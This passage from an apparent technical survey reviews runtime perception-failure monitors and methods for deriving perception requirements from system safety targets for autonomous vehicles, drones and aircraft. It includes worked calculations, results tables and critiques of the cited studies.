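Suppose the radar detects a vehicle ahead, the camera misses it, and the software that combines the two sensors discards the radar detection. A fault detector finds the disagreement and uses earlier frames to infer that the camera is wrong. A scene generator then puts the vehicle back where the radar detected it. The radar may not show whether the object is a car or a cyclist, so the generator produces a probability distribution over plausible scenes. A forecasting network samples possible futures for the perceived scene and for the plausible scenes, with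 the car's plan held fixed. Each future gets a penalty, based for example on how close the car comes to other road users.

Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in a plausible scene. The threshold θ is the level that A stays at or below with probability p, where p is a setting such as 0.95. The relative risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

If the missed vehicle is parked in a side street, B has nearly the same distribution as A and R is small. If it is on a collision course, almost every sampled B is above θ and R is close to 1.

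A and B are related because most of the scene is the same, but the software samples them separately, so the samples don't show how they vary together. Antonante and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds for any relationship between them. If v is the probability that B is at or below θ, and v is less than p, then R is at least 1 − v/p. With p = 0.95 and v = 0.05, R is at least 0.947. The monitor subtracts an allowance for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.9.

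With p = 0.95, 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the alarm triggers only if about 94% or more of the plausible costs exceed the 99th percentile of the perceived costs. If the cost counted only collisions, a missed pedestrian with a 50% chance of stepping in front of the car would not trigger it. But the paper's costs rise with closeness, so a pedestrian beside the road can raise the cost in almost every future, including those without a collision.

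To test the monitor, Antonante and colleagues designed 100 20-second scenarios in nuPlan and inserted a perception failure into each. The car missed an obstacle in 35 scenarios, detected one that wasn't there in 30, made an error such as a wrong speed or heading in 30, and misjudged its own position in 5. It crashed in 24. A good monitor would raise an alarm in those 24 scenarios and no others.

They compared it with two baselines. One raises an alarm if a collision is very likely in the plausible scene and more likely there than in the perceived scene. The other uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates whether a collision is possible if both vehicles steer towards each other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that came before a crash, and recall is the share of crashes with an alarm.

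| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, distance-based cost, p = 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Relative risk, distance-based cost, p = 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Relative risk, time-to-collision cost, p = 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Collision probability, best setting | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Reachability | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The baselines caught about as many crashes as the new monitor, but judging from their published scores, they raised about 57 and 71 false alarms in the 76 harmless scenarios, compared with 5 for the new monitor's best version. That version's median warning came 3.0 seconds before the crash. The car needs 2.5 seconds to brake to a stop from 15 m/s, so the median warning leaves only half a second to spare.

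The statistical guarantee does not seem to cover the best result, which uses p = 0.99. With 1,000 samples, the allowance for sampling error is 3.9 percentage points, so the formula requires a cost that 102.9% of the samples stay below. This is impossible, and the lower bound on R is then always zero. The published alarms at that setting must come from code that handles this case differently.

The plausible scenes were also unrealistically accurate. Antonante and colleagues created them by adding noise to the true scene, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in position, instead of running a fault detector. A real system would sometimes miss the failure or reconstruct the wrong scene. They also measured only whether an alarm came before a crash, not whether responding to it would have prevented the crash.

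Relative risk is similar to excess cost because it measures only the danger that the perception failure adds. If the car correctly detects a vehicle cutting in but misjudges the speed of a distant cyclist, the monitor gives no warning, and the planner has to avoid the vehicle. This is reasonable only if the planner responds well to dangers that the perception system detects.

### Checking a forecast against what happens next

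*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) checks predictions against what road users then do. At each planning cycle, the car samples a set of possible futures for each nearby road user and calculates the planning cost of each future. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector compares the observed cost with the predicted costs and raises an alarm if the observed cost is unusually high. For example, the network may expect a vehicle to stay in its lane. If the vehicle turns into the car's lane instead, the cost is higher than nearly all the predictions. If it turns away from the car's lane, the forecast is just as wrong, but the cost falls and there is no alarm. The comparison takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already computed the costs.

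An anomaly is an observed cost in the top fraction p of the predicted distribution. The detector sees only M samples of that distribution, so it raises an alarm when the observed cost is at least as high as the sample with rank M − n, counting from the lowest. If X is the number of samples that fall in the top fraction p, which has a binomial distribution, then

chance of a false alarm ≤ P(X ≤ n) and chance of a miss ≤ P(X > n).

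With M = 100 and p = 5%, choosing n = 9 limits misses to 2.8% but false alarms only to 97.2%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so an engineer can make only one of them small, although the actual error rates can both be low.

Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 forecasts from 260 nuPlan scenarios. They labelled each forecast from plots of the predicted and true paths, without using costs or likelihoods, and judged 3.5% to be harmful errors. The table shows each detector at its best threshold, which they chose on the same data. The area under the curve is the probability that a harmful error gets a higher score than a harmless case.

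| Detector | Area under curve | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost against predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Earlier test for rising cost, partial version | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Earlier test for rising cost, uniform version | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed path | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

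The likelihood test, the plain uncertainty threshold in this comparison, was worst on both kinds of error. Because harmful errors are rare, even the best detector would catch about 83 of 90 harmful errors and raise about 208 false alarms, so only 29% of its alarms would be correct. Under the intervention rule, those alarms justify intervening if the avoidable harm is more than 3.5 times the loss from intervening. For the likelihood test, the harm would have to be about 18 times that loss.

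With p = 5% and the limit on misses set to 5%, the detector missed 13.9% of the human-labelled errors. The theorem behind this limit covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. It does not ensure that the dangerous cases are those in the top 5% of predicted costs, and the best threshold in the test was about the top 35%.

Repeated checks also cause false alarms. Even with a perfect forecast, the observed cost falls in the top 5% of the forecast in one check out of twenty, so 40 independent checks have an 87% chance of including at least one anomaly. This is probably why the method flagged all 96 drives in Nakamura and colleagues' comparison. Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several anomalies before raising an alarm, but this would delay a warning that already comes only after the cost has started to rise.

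### Detecting a change in conditions by its cost

Out-of-distribution detectors check whether a robot's working conditions differ from those in its training data, usually by looking at the images or the network's confidence. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the robot's results instead. It counts new conditions as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected cost is higher under them than in training.

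They first compute an upper limit on the expected cost under training conditions, using PAC-Bayes theory. The limit is the average cost in m training environments plus √R, where

R = [D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

D measures how far training moved the distribution of the network's parameters from one chosen beforehand, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The robot then works in n new environments. If its average cost there exceeds the limit by τ, the probability of seeing so high an average by chance is at most

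exp(−2nτ²).

A value below 5% triggers the alarm. The test detects a large drop in performance quickly but needs many more attempts to detect a small one. Suppose each failed grasp counts as 1 and the limit is 0.1, the value the paper reports for an arm trained to pick up mugs. If every new grasp fails, the alarm goes off after two attempts. If half fail, it takes 10 attempts, and if a fifth fail, about 150. However, the formula can't give a limit below 0.14 for the paper's 500 training mugs and δ = 0.01, so the reported 0.1 looks too low. With a limit of 0.14, detecting a failure rate of one fifth would take over 400 attempts.

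When Farid and colleagues gave the arm bowls instead of mugs, the detectors raised an alarm after four grasps in simulation and three on a real arm. They also flew a drone through obstacles while a fan blew at it. The drone's controller received only depth images, which don't show wind, so a detector based on the network's output could not have found the cause. The cost-based detectors raised an alarm at the highest fan speed, about 5 m/s. In another hardware test, with narrower gaps between obstacles, they raised no alarm in ten flights.

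Another simulation tested a harmless change, in which the drone faced a different arrangement of obstacles but its expected cost stayed almost the same. Two detectors based on the network's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

A second version of the method puts a confidence interval around the difference in expected cost. The possible results are that conditions are worse than in training, that they are no worse, or that there is too little data to tell. The engineer sets separate limits on the chance of wrongly reaching each of the first two results. Both versions require costs that the robot has already incurred, so they can help decide whether to keep a delivery robot in a new building, but not whether the robot should brake. The guarantees also apply to a batch of fixed size, so running the test after every attempt would raise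 the chance of a false alarm above the stated 5%.

### Learning where perception goes wrong

The intervention rule requires an estimate of the probability of harm before any harm occurs. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, train a second model to predict the perception system's errors from the raw sensor data. They write the perception system's estimate as x combined with an error drawn from a distribution φ(z, y), where x is the true value, z is the sensor data and y is the other inputs. The second model learns φ. Several earlier methods predicted only whether perception would succeed or fail, which gives a planner no information about the size or direction of the error.

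The training data come from the robot's own recordings, without human labels. A robot often measures the same thing with different sensors or from different places. If the measurements disagree, the perception system made an error, and the disagreement shows roughly how large it was. The second model can then associate errors with their visible causes, such as a surface without texture, where stereo cameras can't match points between the two images. Because the robot keeps collecting recordings, the predictions can improve where it works. Rabiee and Biswas applied the method to stereo depth estimation and to visual mapping, and report that it significantly reduced errors in the robot's estimate of its state.

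The output is still an uncertainty measure in the units of the estimate, but it can change a decision about risk. Suppose a distance error has a standard deviation of 1 m in ordinary frames and 6 m in the 10% of frames with glare. The standard deviation over all frames is then 2.1 m. At 10 m/s, the braking car crashes only if it overestimates the distance by more than 11.7 m for the whole approach. A Gaussian distribution with the 2.1 m standard deviation gives a negligible crash risk in every frame. A model that recognises glare uses 6 m in those frames and gives a risk of 2.6%, above the 1% threshold for braking.

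The method can't detect errors that all the measurements share. If fog affects the camera and the second sensor in the same way, their results agree and the recording contains no sign of a mistake.

### Looking again

A robot that is unsure can also collect more data before it acts. By the value-of-information argument, another look is worth at most the expected improvement in the decision. In the van example, knowing the exact distance is worth 0.9, so a second look is worth at most 0.9, and only if it finishes while the car can still brake in time. If the van were 40 m further away, a second look would be worth nothing because the car would keep driving regardless of the result.

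*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler trigger. The system gives an image to a network that writes a driving plan in words. Conformal calibration converts the network's visual confidence into a score, intended as a lower limit on the probability that the network has identified the objects correctly. If the score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly before taking a new image, and repeats this until an image passes. On 50 driving scenes, this raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936.

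Part of that increase is automatic, because the procedure keeps only images that score above 0.7. The calibration applies to images chosen at random, not to an image that passed after several attempts, so the higher average doesn't prove the network made fewer mistakes. The trigger also doesn't depend on the task, so the robot would look again at a doubtful object beside the road even if the object's identity made no difference to the plan.

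da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026), in *When to Make a Decision*, propose a system in which the task determines when the robot has looked enough. In their example, a robot has to collect all the mugs in an unfamiliar room, and a vase hides part of the table. The robot could move to the other side of the table, open a cupboard, ask the user whether there are more mugs, or start collecting. It would keep a record of each possible object, with its estimated position, category and confidence, and compare the actions by their cost, their risk and how much task-relevant uncertainty they would remove. An object that looks doubtful would call for a closer inspection, while an ambiguous instruction would call for a question.

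da Silva Barros and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They plan to run it in simulation and on a humanoid torso with a wheeled base, and to measure task success, the number of steps and the change in uncertainty after each look. The proposal gives no formula for when information is sufficient. It says that the robot will act once its confidence passes a defined threshold. If that threshold is the same for moving a plastic mug and a full glass, the system will have the same weakness as a fixed limit on the standard deviation.

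### Policies with no separate perception module

A vision-language-action model is a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot movements. It has no separate estimate ŝ for a monitor to check, and often no planner whose cost function the monitor could use. An engineer can still measure the predicted actions, the network's internal (latent) state, or a forecast of the outcome.

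A large spread in the predicted actions can be a misleading sign of risk. If an arm can reach round a cup on either side, the distribution has two peaks and a large variance, although both movements would succeed. Agia therefore measures whether the policy's successive predictions are consistent. Suppose the policy predicts the next 16 movements, carries out the first eight, then predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the first prediction cover the same period as the first eight of the second, so the monitor can compute a statistical distance between the two predicted distributions for that period. The distance stays small if the policy keeps predicting movements to the left of the cup, and grows if it switches back and forth between sides. An engineer can set the alarm threshold from successful runs, without any recorded failures.

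A policy can also be consistent and wrong, such as when it repeatedly closes the gripper beside the cup. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that checks the camera images for progress on the task. The tests used policies that generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, on tasks that included closing a box in simulation and pushing in a real chair. The consistency score doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, so indecision over a foam block can score as high as indecision over a glass of water.

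Two of the safety filters described earlier, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter, monitor latent states. UNISafe has a similar weakness because its score measures how unfamiliar a movement is, not how much harm it would do. Cao and Bansal's filter is closer to a goal-oriented measure because it uses the safety value.

A forecast of the outcome is closest to what the intervention rule needs. Bhatt and colleagues ask their network whether its plan obeys ten traffic rules, such as waiting for pedestrians, and use the probability of the answer "yes" as a raw score. They calibrate this score on 400 simulated images, using a program to check the plans against the rules. The robot carries out a plan only if the calibrated score is at least 0.7. After fine-tuning, 4 of the network's plans for the 50 test scenes broke a rule. All of them scored below 0.7, so withholding low-scoring plans reduced violations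 from 8% to zero.

Four violations are too few to show how reliable the check is. A monitor that caught only half of all bad plans would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many acceptable plans the robot also withheld, so we don't know how much the check hinders the robot. The score also gives all ten rules the same weight, so waiting at a green light when nobody is crossing counts as much as driving on when there is a pedestrian ahead.

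## Deriving perception requirements from a system-level target

Before a robot goes into service, an engineer has to decide how good its perception model must be, usually by working backwards from a limit on how often the whole robot may fail. Suppose the braking car may crash in at most 5% of approaches. At 15 m/s, it crashes if it overestimates the distance by more than 1.25 m, and a Gaussian error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. If one error lasts for the whole approach, its standard deviation can be at most 1.25 / 1.645 = 0.76 m. At 10 m/s, the car can tolerate an overestimate of 11.7 m, so the standard deviation can be up to 7.1 m.

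With a new error in every frame at 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s has a 0.6% chance of a collision even if the standard deviation is 3 m, which meets the target. A requirement on the standard deviation must therefore also give the speed and how long errors last. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends specifications of this kind, with a detection range for each driving scenario and limits on uncertainty and timing.

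### Contracts between modules

When the downstream modules are too complicated for a formula, engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts. A module's contract lists assumptions about its inputs and surroundings, and what the module guarantees if they hold. The perception model has to guarantee whatever the planner assumes. An engineer who knows the contracts for the whole robot and for the downstream modules can calculate the perception model's contract, called the quotient in contract theory.

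Deglurkar and colleagues use this idea to derive a requirement on an uncertainty measure. Their system-level requirement is P(J > c) < α, where J is the cost of the robot's command, c is the highest acceptable cost and α is the allowed probability of exceeding it. Let l be a summary of the uncertainty measure and the error together, such as the calibration error, and let z be the type of scene. Adding up all the combinations gives

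P(J > c) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_l P(l | z) P(J > c | l, z) < α.

The last factor, P(J > c | l, z), describes how the downstream modules perform with each combination, and the engineer measures it by running them. P(z) is how common each type of scene is. The inequality then limits P(l | z), which is how often the perception model produces each combination in a given type of scene.

Suppose α is 5% and there is only one type of scene. The robot fails in 2% of cases when calibration error is low and in 30% when it is high. If a share h of cases has high calibration error, the requirement is

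0.02(1 − h) + 0.30h ≤ 0.05,

so h can be at most 10.7%. If a better planner reduces the 30% to 10%, h can be as high as 37.5%. But if the robot failed in 6% of cases even with low calibration error, no improvement in calibration would meet the target, and the engineer would have to improve something else.

The limit on how often high calibration error may occur can depend heavily on the type of scene. Suppose another vehicle is close in 20% of cases. In those cases, the failure probability is 6% with low calibration error and 90% with high calibration error. In the others, it is 1% and 15%. The averages are still 2% and 30%. If high calibration error occurs only when the other vehicle is far away, the limit is 21% of all cases. If it occurs only when the vehicle is close, the limit is 3.6% of all cases. With a single limit of 10.7%, some unsafe models would therefore pass and some safe ones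 would fail.

Probabilistic contracts can also be misleading when their assumptions rarely hold. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee is true or the assumption is false. For example, suppose the contract is "if it is raining, the position error stays below 1 m", and it rains in 5% of runs. A detector that breaks the guarantee in every rainy run still satisfies the contract in 95% of all runs. An engineer should also check how often the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

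### Uncertainty requirements for driving and runway monitoring

In their driving system, Deglurkar and colleagues study the forecaster, which reports an uncertainty value between 0 and 1. The summary l consists of this value and whether the forecast's average position error is above 1.5 m. The scene type z is whether the nearest vehicle is within 5 m. For each of 12,452 data points from recorded drives, they kept the forecast fixed, ran the planner with a range of uncertainty values, and counted how often the relative cost exceeded 0.02.

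The plans were scored with two costs. The safety cost depends only on how close the car comes to other road users, while the "holistic" cost also includes progress, lane position and control effort. With the planner that keeps further from the nearest vehicle when uncertainty is high, higher uncertainty values made safety failures rarer but holistic failures more common. The safety target is therefore not enough on its own, because a forecaster that always reported maximum uncertainty would have a good chance of meeting it without providing any information about uncertainty.

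Under both costs, the planner that keeps to its lane usually failed least often when the uncertainty value σ was about 0.5. This is probably because its formula multiplies the collision and progress terms by σ and the other terms by 1/(1 − σ). The relative weight of the collision and progress terms is therefore σ(1 − σ), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at σ = 0 and σ = 1. Deglurkar and colleagues wanted the planner to rely less on uncertain forecasts, but their formula also makes it ignore completely certain ones. A requirement derived from this planner would favour forecasters that report medium uncertainty, so it would be better to correct the planner first.

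For the runway system, l is the calibration error of the detector's confidence scores over one track, the sequence of detections that the tracker assigns to one object. The calculation sorts the detections into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct detections, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its bin. Deglurkar and colleagues did not include a scene variable because they found that calibration error alone could explain the tracker's performance. A track counts as a failure if the tracker's probability that the object exists is wrong by more than 0.4. The data come from 12 test conditions, each a landing with particular vehicles on the ground.

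They compared three trackers that use the scores:

- The naive tracker converts each score q directly into odds, q/(1 − q).
- The regression tracker uses the mean and variance of recent scores in a linear model.
- The histogram tracker looks up the same mean and variance in histograms built from earlier data.

Failures became more common as calibration error rose, most steeply for the naive tracker. That tracker multiplies the odds from successive frames, which makes it sensitive to poorly calibrated scores. Starting from even odds, three scores of 0.8 give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98% probability that the object exists. If the detector should have reported 0.6 each time, the correct probability is 77%. The regression and histogram trackers tolerated more calibration error, so they allow a looser requirement on the detector, like the better planner in the 5% example.

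These failure probabilities may not hold for another detector. Deglurkar and colleagues ran the detector and tracker together, so they measured how each tracker responds to this detector's mistakes. A different detector could have the same calibration error but make mistakes that do more harm.

An average calibration error also counts errors that can't affect the robot's decision. *Design and Evaluation of Object Classifiers for Probabilistic Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, by Ullah, Fan and Wongpiromsarn, points out that a probability has to be most accurate near the threshold where the controller changes its action. Take a car that brakes when the chance of a collision is above 1%. If the model reports 0.5% when the true chance is 3%, the error is only 2.5 percentage points, but the car doesn't brake when it should. If the model reports 60% when the true chance is 90%, the error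 is 30 points, but the car still brakes. A calibration requirement should therefore be strictest near the decision threshold.

### How much the input can change

Deglurkar and colleagues' second analysis measures how far the system's input can change before its average cost exceeds a limit c. If ε is the size of the change, the set of tolerable changes is

S = {ε : average cost with change ε < c},

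and the robustness score is the share of the tested range that S covers. Running the whole system for every ε would take too long, so they run it for a few values and fit a Gaussian process, which gives a curve with error bars. A value of ε counts as tolerable only if the curve is below c with 90% confidence.

For the runway system, ε was a constant added to the brightness of every pixel, and they measured the cost at 11 values of it. They also included a baseline tracker that ignores confidence scores and starts a track when it has received detections in enough frames. The limits were 0.45 for the miss rate and 0.11 for the false alarm rate:

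| Tracker | Miss rate, normal brightness | Robustness, misses | False alarm rate, normal brightness | Robustness, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.217 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.798 |
| Naive | 0.286 | 0.218 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Regression | 0.227 | 0.774 | 0.075 | 0.556 |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 0.823 | 0.079 | 0.169 |

The baseline had the best robustness scores for misses and false alarms. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that when a change in brightness makes the detector miss real objects or report false ones, a tracker can do little to recover, even if it uses the detector's scores. The baseline was less robust for position accuracy, where it scored zero and the other trackers scored between 0.185 and 0.315.

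A tracker can have a robustness score of zero without failing at every brightness. At normal brightness, the naive tracker's false alarm rate was 0.032, well below the limit of 0.11, but its set of tolerable changes was empty. The error bars were probably too wide for any value to pass the 90% test, so the score may partly reflect the small number of measurements.

The driving experiment varied the acceleration and steering rate in the last step of the nearest vehicle's history. Under the holistic cost, both lane-keeping designs tolerated every tested change, while the baseline planner tolerated 9% of the range. Under the safety cost, the lane-keeping designs tolerated none of the changes and had by far the highest average costs. One design that avoids other vehicles had a lower average safety cost than the baseline and tolerated 7.3% of the range, against the baseline's 3.6%, but it did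 worse on the holistic cost. No design that used uncertainty beat the baseline on both average cost and robustness under both costs.

The avoiding planner had a lower holistic cost than the baseline when it used the spread around the most likely path as its uncertainty measure, but a higher one when it used the spread across the alternative paths.

Both analyses treat the system as open-loop, meaning its output does not affect its next input. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A 5% target for the driving system would therefore limit the share of bad plans, not the share of journeys that end in a crash. On the road, the planner may replace a bad plan a fraction of a second later, or the car may follow it to a position that makes the next forecast worse.

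### Searching for every acceptable perception model

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, include this feedback by simulating the whole robot in a closed loop. They describe a perception model by a few numbers η, such as the standard deviations of its errors, and search for the set

I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ},

where P_fail(η) is the probability that a simulated run ends in failure and γ is the limit. Any perception model whose numbers fall in this set is acceptable.

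Katz and colleagues' first example is a pendulum like the one in Corso and colleagues' work, with a failure limit of 10%. Here η contains the standard deviations of the errors in angle and angular speed. To get a reference answer, Katz and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs at each of 441 combinations of these values, 4.41 million in total.

They then looked for ways to use fewer runs. One method treats each combination as a separate experiment and chooses which one to run next. If a combination has had p successes and q failures, a beta distribution with parameters 1 + p and 1 + q describes its probability of success. The method accepts the combination when there is a 95% probability that its failure rate is below the limit. A combination needs at least 28 runs to pass this test, even if none of them fail.

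The new method, smoothing bandits, also counts the results from nearby combinations, giving less weight to those further away. In the pendulum example, it found most of the safe combinations after only 500 runs, barely more than one per combination. Nearly all the evidence for each combination therefore comes from its neighbours, which is valid only if the failure probability changes slowly between them. After 2,000 runs, the method had accepted two unsafe combinations. Katz and colleagues therefore use the data to set how far results are shared around each combination, with a shorter distance where the failure probability changes quickly.

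Their second example is the camera-based system that steers an aircraft clear of other traffic. The probability of detecting another aircraft at a distance of r metres is

P(r) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for 200 < r < 1,000,

and zero at other distances. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, the probability is 75% at 500 m and just over 50% near 1,000 m. The third number is the camera's horizontal field of view, from 30° to 100°. Katz and colleagues searched for all the combinations that kept the share of encounters ending in a near mid-air collision below 30%. Smoothing bandits needed the fewest runs in both examples, and at least 95% of the combinations they accepted were safe.

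To make the requirement conservative, the lines were chosen to stay at or below the detection rates of Corso and colleagues' two networks. In 200 test encounters, the simplified models led to more near collisions than the real networks did.

The result is a region in which one characteristic can compensate for another. For example, a detector with a wider field of view might be acceptable with a lower detection rate. Separate limits for each characteristic would have to define a box inside this region, which would exclude some safe detectors.

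Such a requirement still depends on which numbers the engineer includes. The three numbers here leave out how long misses last, so a detector with isolated misses can have the same numbers as a more dangerous one that keeps missing the same aircraft.

### From a confusion matrix to a safety requirement

Engineers often describe a classifier by its confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to objects of each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses this matrix to compute the probability that a car meets a formal safety requirement. It expresses the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never stops before this point".

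In their example, a car moves along a row of cells towards a crossing. If a pedestrian is waiting, it must stop in the cell just before the crossing. If there is another object or nothing there, it must not stop. At every step, the classifier labels the scene as "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller chooses the car's next speed from the label. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

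Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x),

where C(y, x) is the probability of label y when the true class is x, and the sum covers every label y that makes the controller move the car from s to s′. These probabilities define a Markov chain, and an existing program, called a model checker, computes the chance that the chain meets the requirement.

With one confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15 and as an object with probability 2/15. A car that starts at the maximum speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Either of those labels makes it slow down in the first nine steps, but the last label must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

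(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 8.9%.

This calculation assumes independent errors. If the first label lasted for the whole approach, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time. This rate is higher than with independent errors because one bad label is enough to cause a failure, and a label that lasts has only one chance to be wrong.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there. Maximising either measure alone cannot meet the requirements both to stop for pedestrians and to avoid stopping when there are none. An engineer can instead set a minimum probability for each requirement and look for a balance of precision and recall that satisfies both.

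### Counting only the errors that change the action

A standard confusion matrix counts each object separately. If five people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds only one, the matrix records four misses, even though the car stops correctly. The later paper *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray) therefore groups detections by the statements the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance range". Each image then gives one result per distance range instead of one per object.

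Badithela and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3, an older object detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes. At distances up to 10 m, it detected 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). It found at least one pedestrian in 22 of the 81 images (27%) where pedestrians were the only objects in that range. For other objects, the rate rose from 20% to 34%. When they put these figures into the Markov chain, grouping by statement gave a higher probability of meeting the safety requirement.

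The grouped matrix suits a car that stops for anyone at the crossing. If the planner had to steer around each person, detecting one person in a group of five would not be enough, and the grouped matrix would make the system look safer than it is. The 27% is also an average over images with different numbers of people, so it may be too high for a lone pedestrian.

With a single matrix for all distances, misses of faraway pedestrians reduce the assumed detection rate even when the car is about to reach the crossing. Using a separate matrix for every 10 m roughly doubled the probability of meeting the requirement at low speeds, but it was still only around 20% with a maximum speed of 1. Badithela and colleagues had not trained the detector on nuScenes, and they did not use a tracker to combine frames.

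In a repeat of the calculation with randomly generated confusion matrices, the car was almost certain to meet the requirement only if the detector recognised pedestrians more than 99% of the time. An engineer could use that figure as a perception requirement for this controller, provided that errors are independent between steps, the scene is static and the car knows where each object is.

Some methods select the relevant errors without relying on one planner. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object as relevant only if minimum rules of behaviour would require a response to it. This test can apply to many planners, but it includes some objects that a particular planner could safely ignore. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*,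 instead convert the system's safety rules into a score and use it as a reward to fine-tune the perception model. In simulation, the whole system was safer with the fine-tuned models than with the originals. The engineer does not have to specify a detection rate, but still has to check afterwards that the system meets its target.

### Aviation targets and single images

Aviation engineers already write probabilistic requirements. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) presents a tool that translates restricted English into a probabilistic temporal logic, and includes examples from an industrial aircraft perception system. One requires a detector to report a runway incursion within 10 time steps with probability above 99.99%. Another requires that if a runway detector is accurate now, it stays accurate for 10 steps with probability above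 99%.

Suppose each step is one image and errors are independent. The incursion detector then has to recognise an incursion in only about 60% of images, because the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The runway detector has to be right in 99.9% of images, because a single error violates its requirement. If errors last for all ten steps, the incursion detector needs 99.99% and the runway detector needs 99%.

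*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a safety target for a whole aircraft system. In its example, a camera looks for "no entry" signs during taxiing, and the system warns the pilots if they approach a prohibited area. Losing the warning is a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows minor failures with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Based on an analysis of how component failures combine, the probability of missed signs is limited to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because an average flight passes two signs.

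The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and has to detect a sign from at most 85 m away. A pilot who takes 3 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 s, for the detector. The detector processes 12 images in that time, and the system confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection.

Suppose the chance of failing to confirm a sign must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴ and misses are independent. The detector may then miss the sign in up to 49% of images if one detection is enough, but in only about 12% if the system needs six. Requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely, and those have their own safety limit.

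Misses in successive images are probably not independent. Pai notes that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, so its mistakes are systematic. Twelve images taken within 1.2 s will look much alike. If the network misses the sign in either all of them or none, the allowed miss rate is 0.02%, regardless of how many detections the system requires.

### Safety standards

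For conventional aircraft, engineers set failure probabilities for hardware but not for software. They develop software more rigorously when its failure would have worse effects. Pai expects regulators to require both approaches for learned components. Regulators including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have published guidance on machine learning, but according to Pai, the aviation guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target, or how to choose the metrics and their acceptable values.

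Several standards cover the safety of automated vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when a driving function has no fault but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous product is safe enough.

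Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that nothing connected safety cases for automated driving, which set requirements for the whole vehicle, with safety cases for learned components, which set requirements for the component. They propose a template for an argument linking the two and apply it to a case study. Their paper predates ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), so it can't show whether that document closes the gap.

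When engineers build such an argument from probabilities, they must also include the conditions under which each probability is valid. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about assumptions on a component's inputs, the simulator's accuracy and the statistics. In the sign example, a supplier could correctly report a miss rate of 40%, below the 49% limit, but the warning system would meet its safety target only if the misses were close to independent.

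## How the measures are validated

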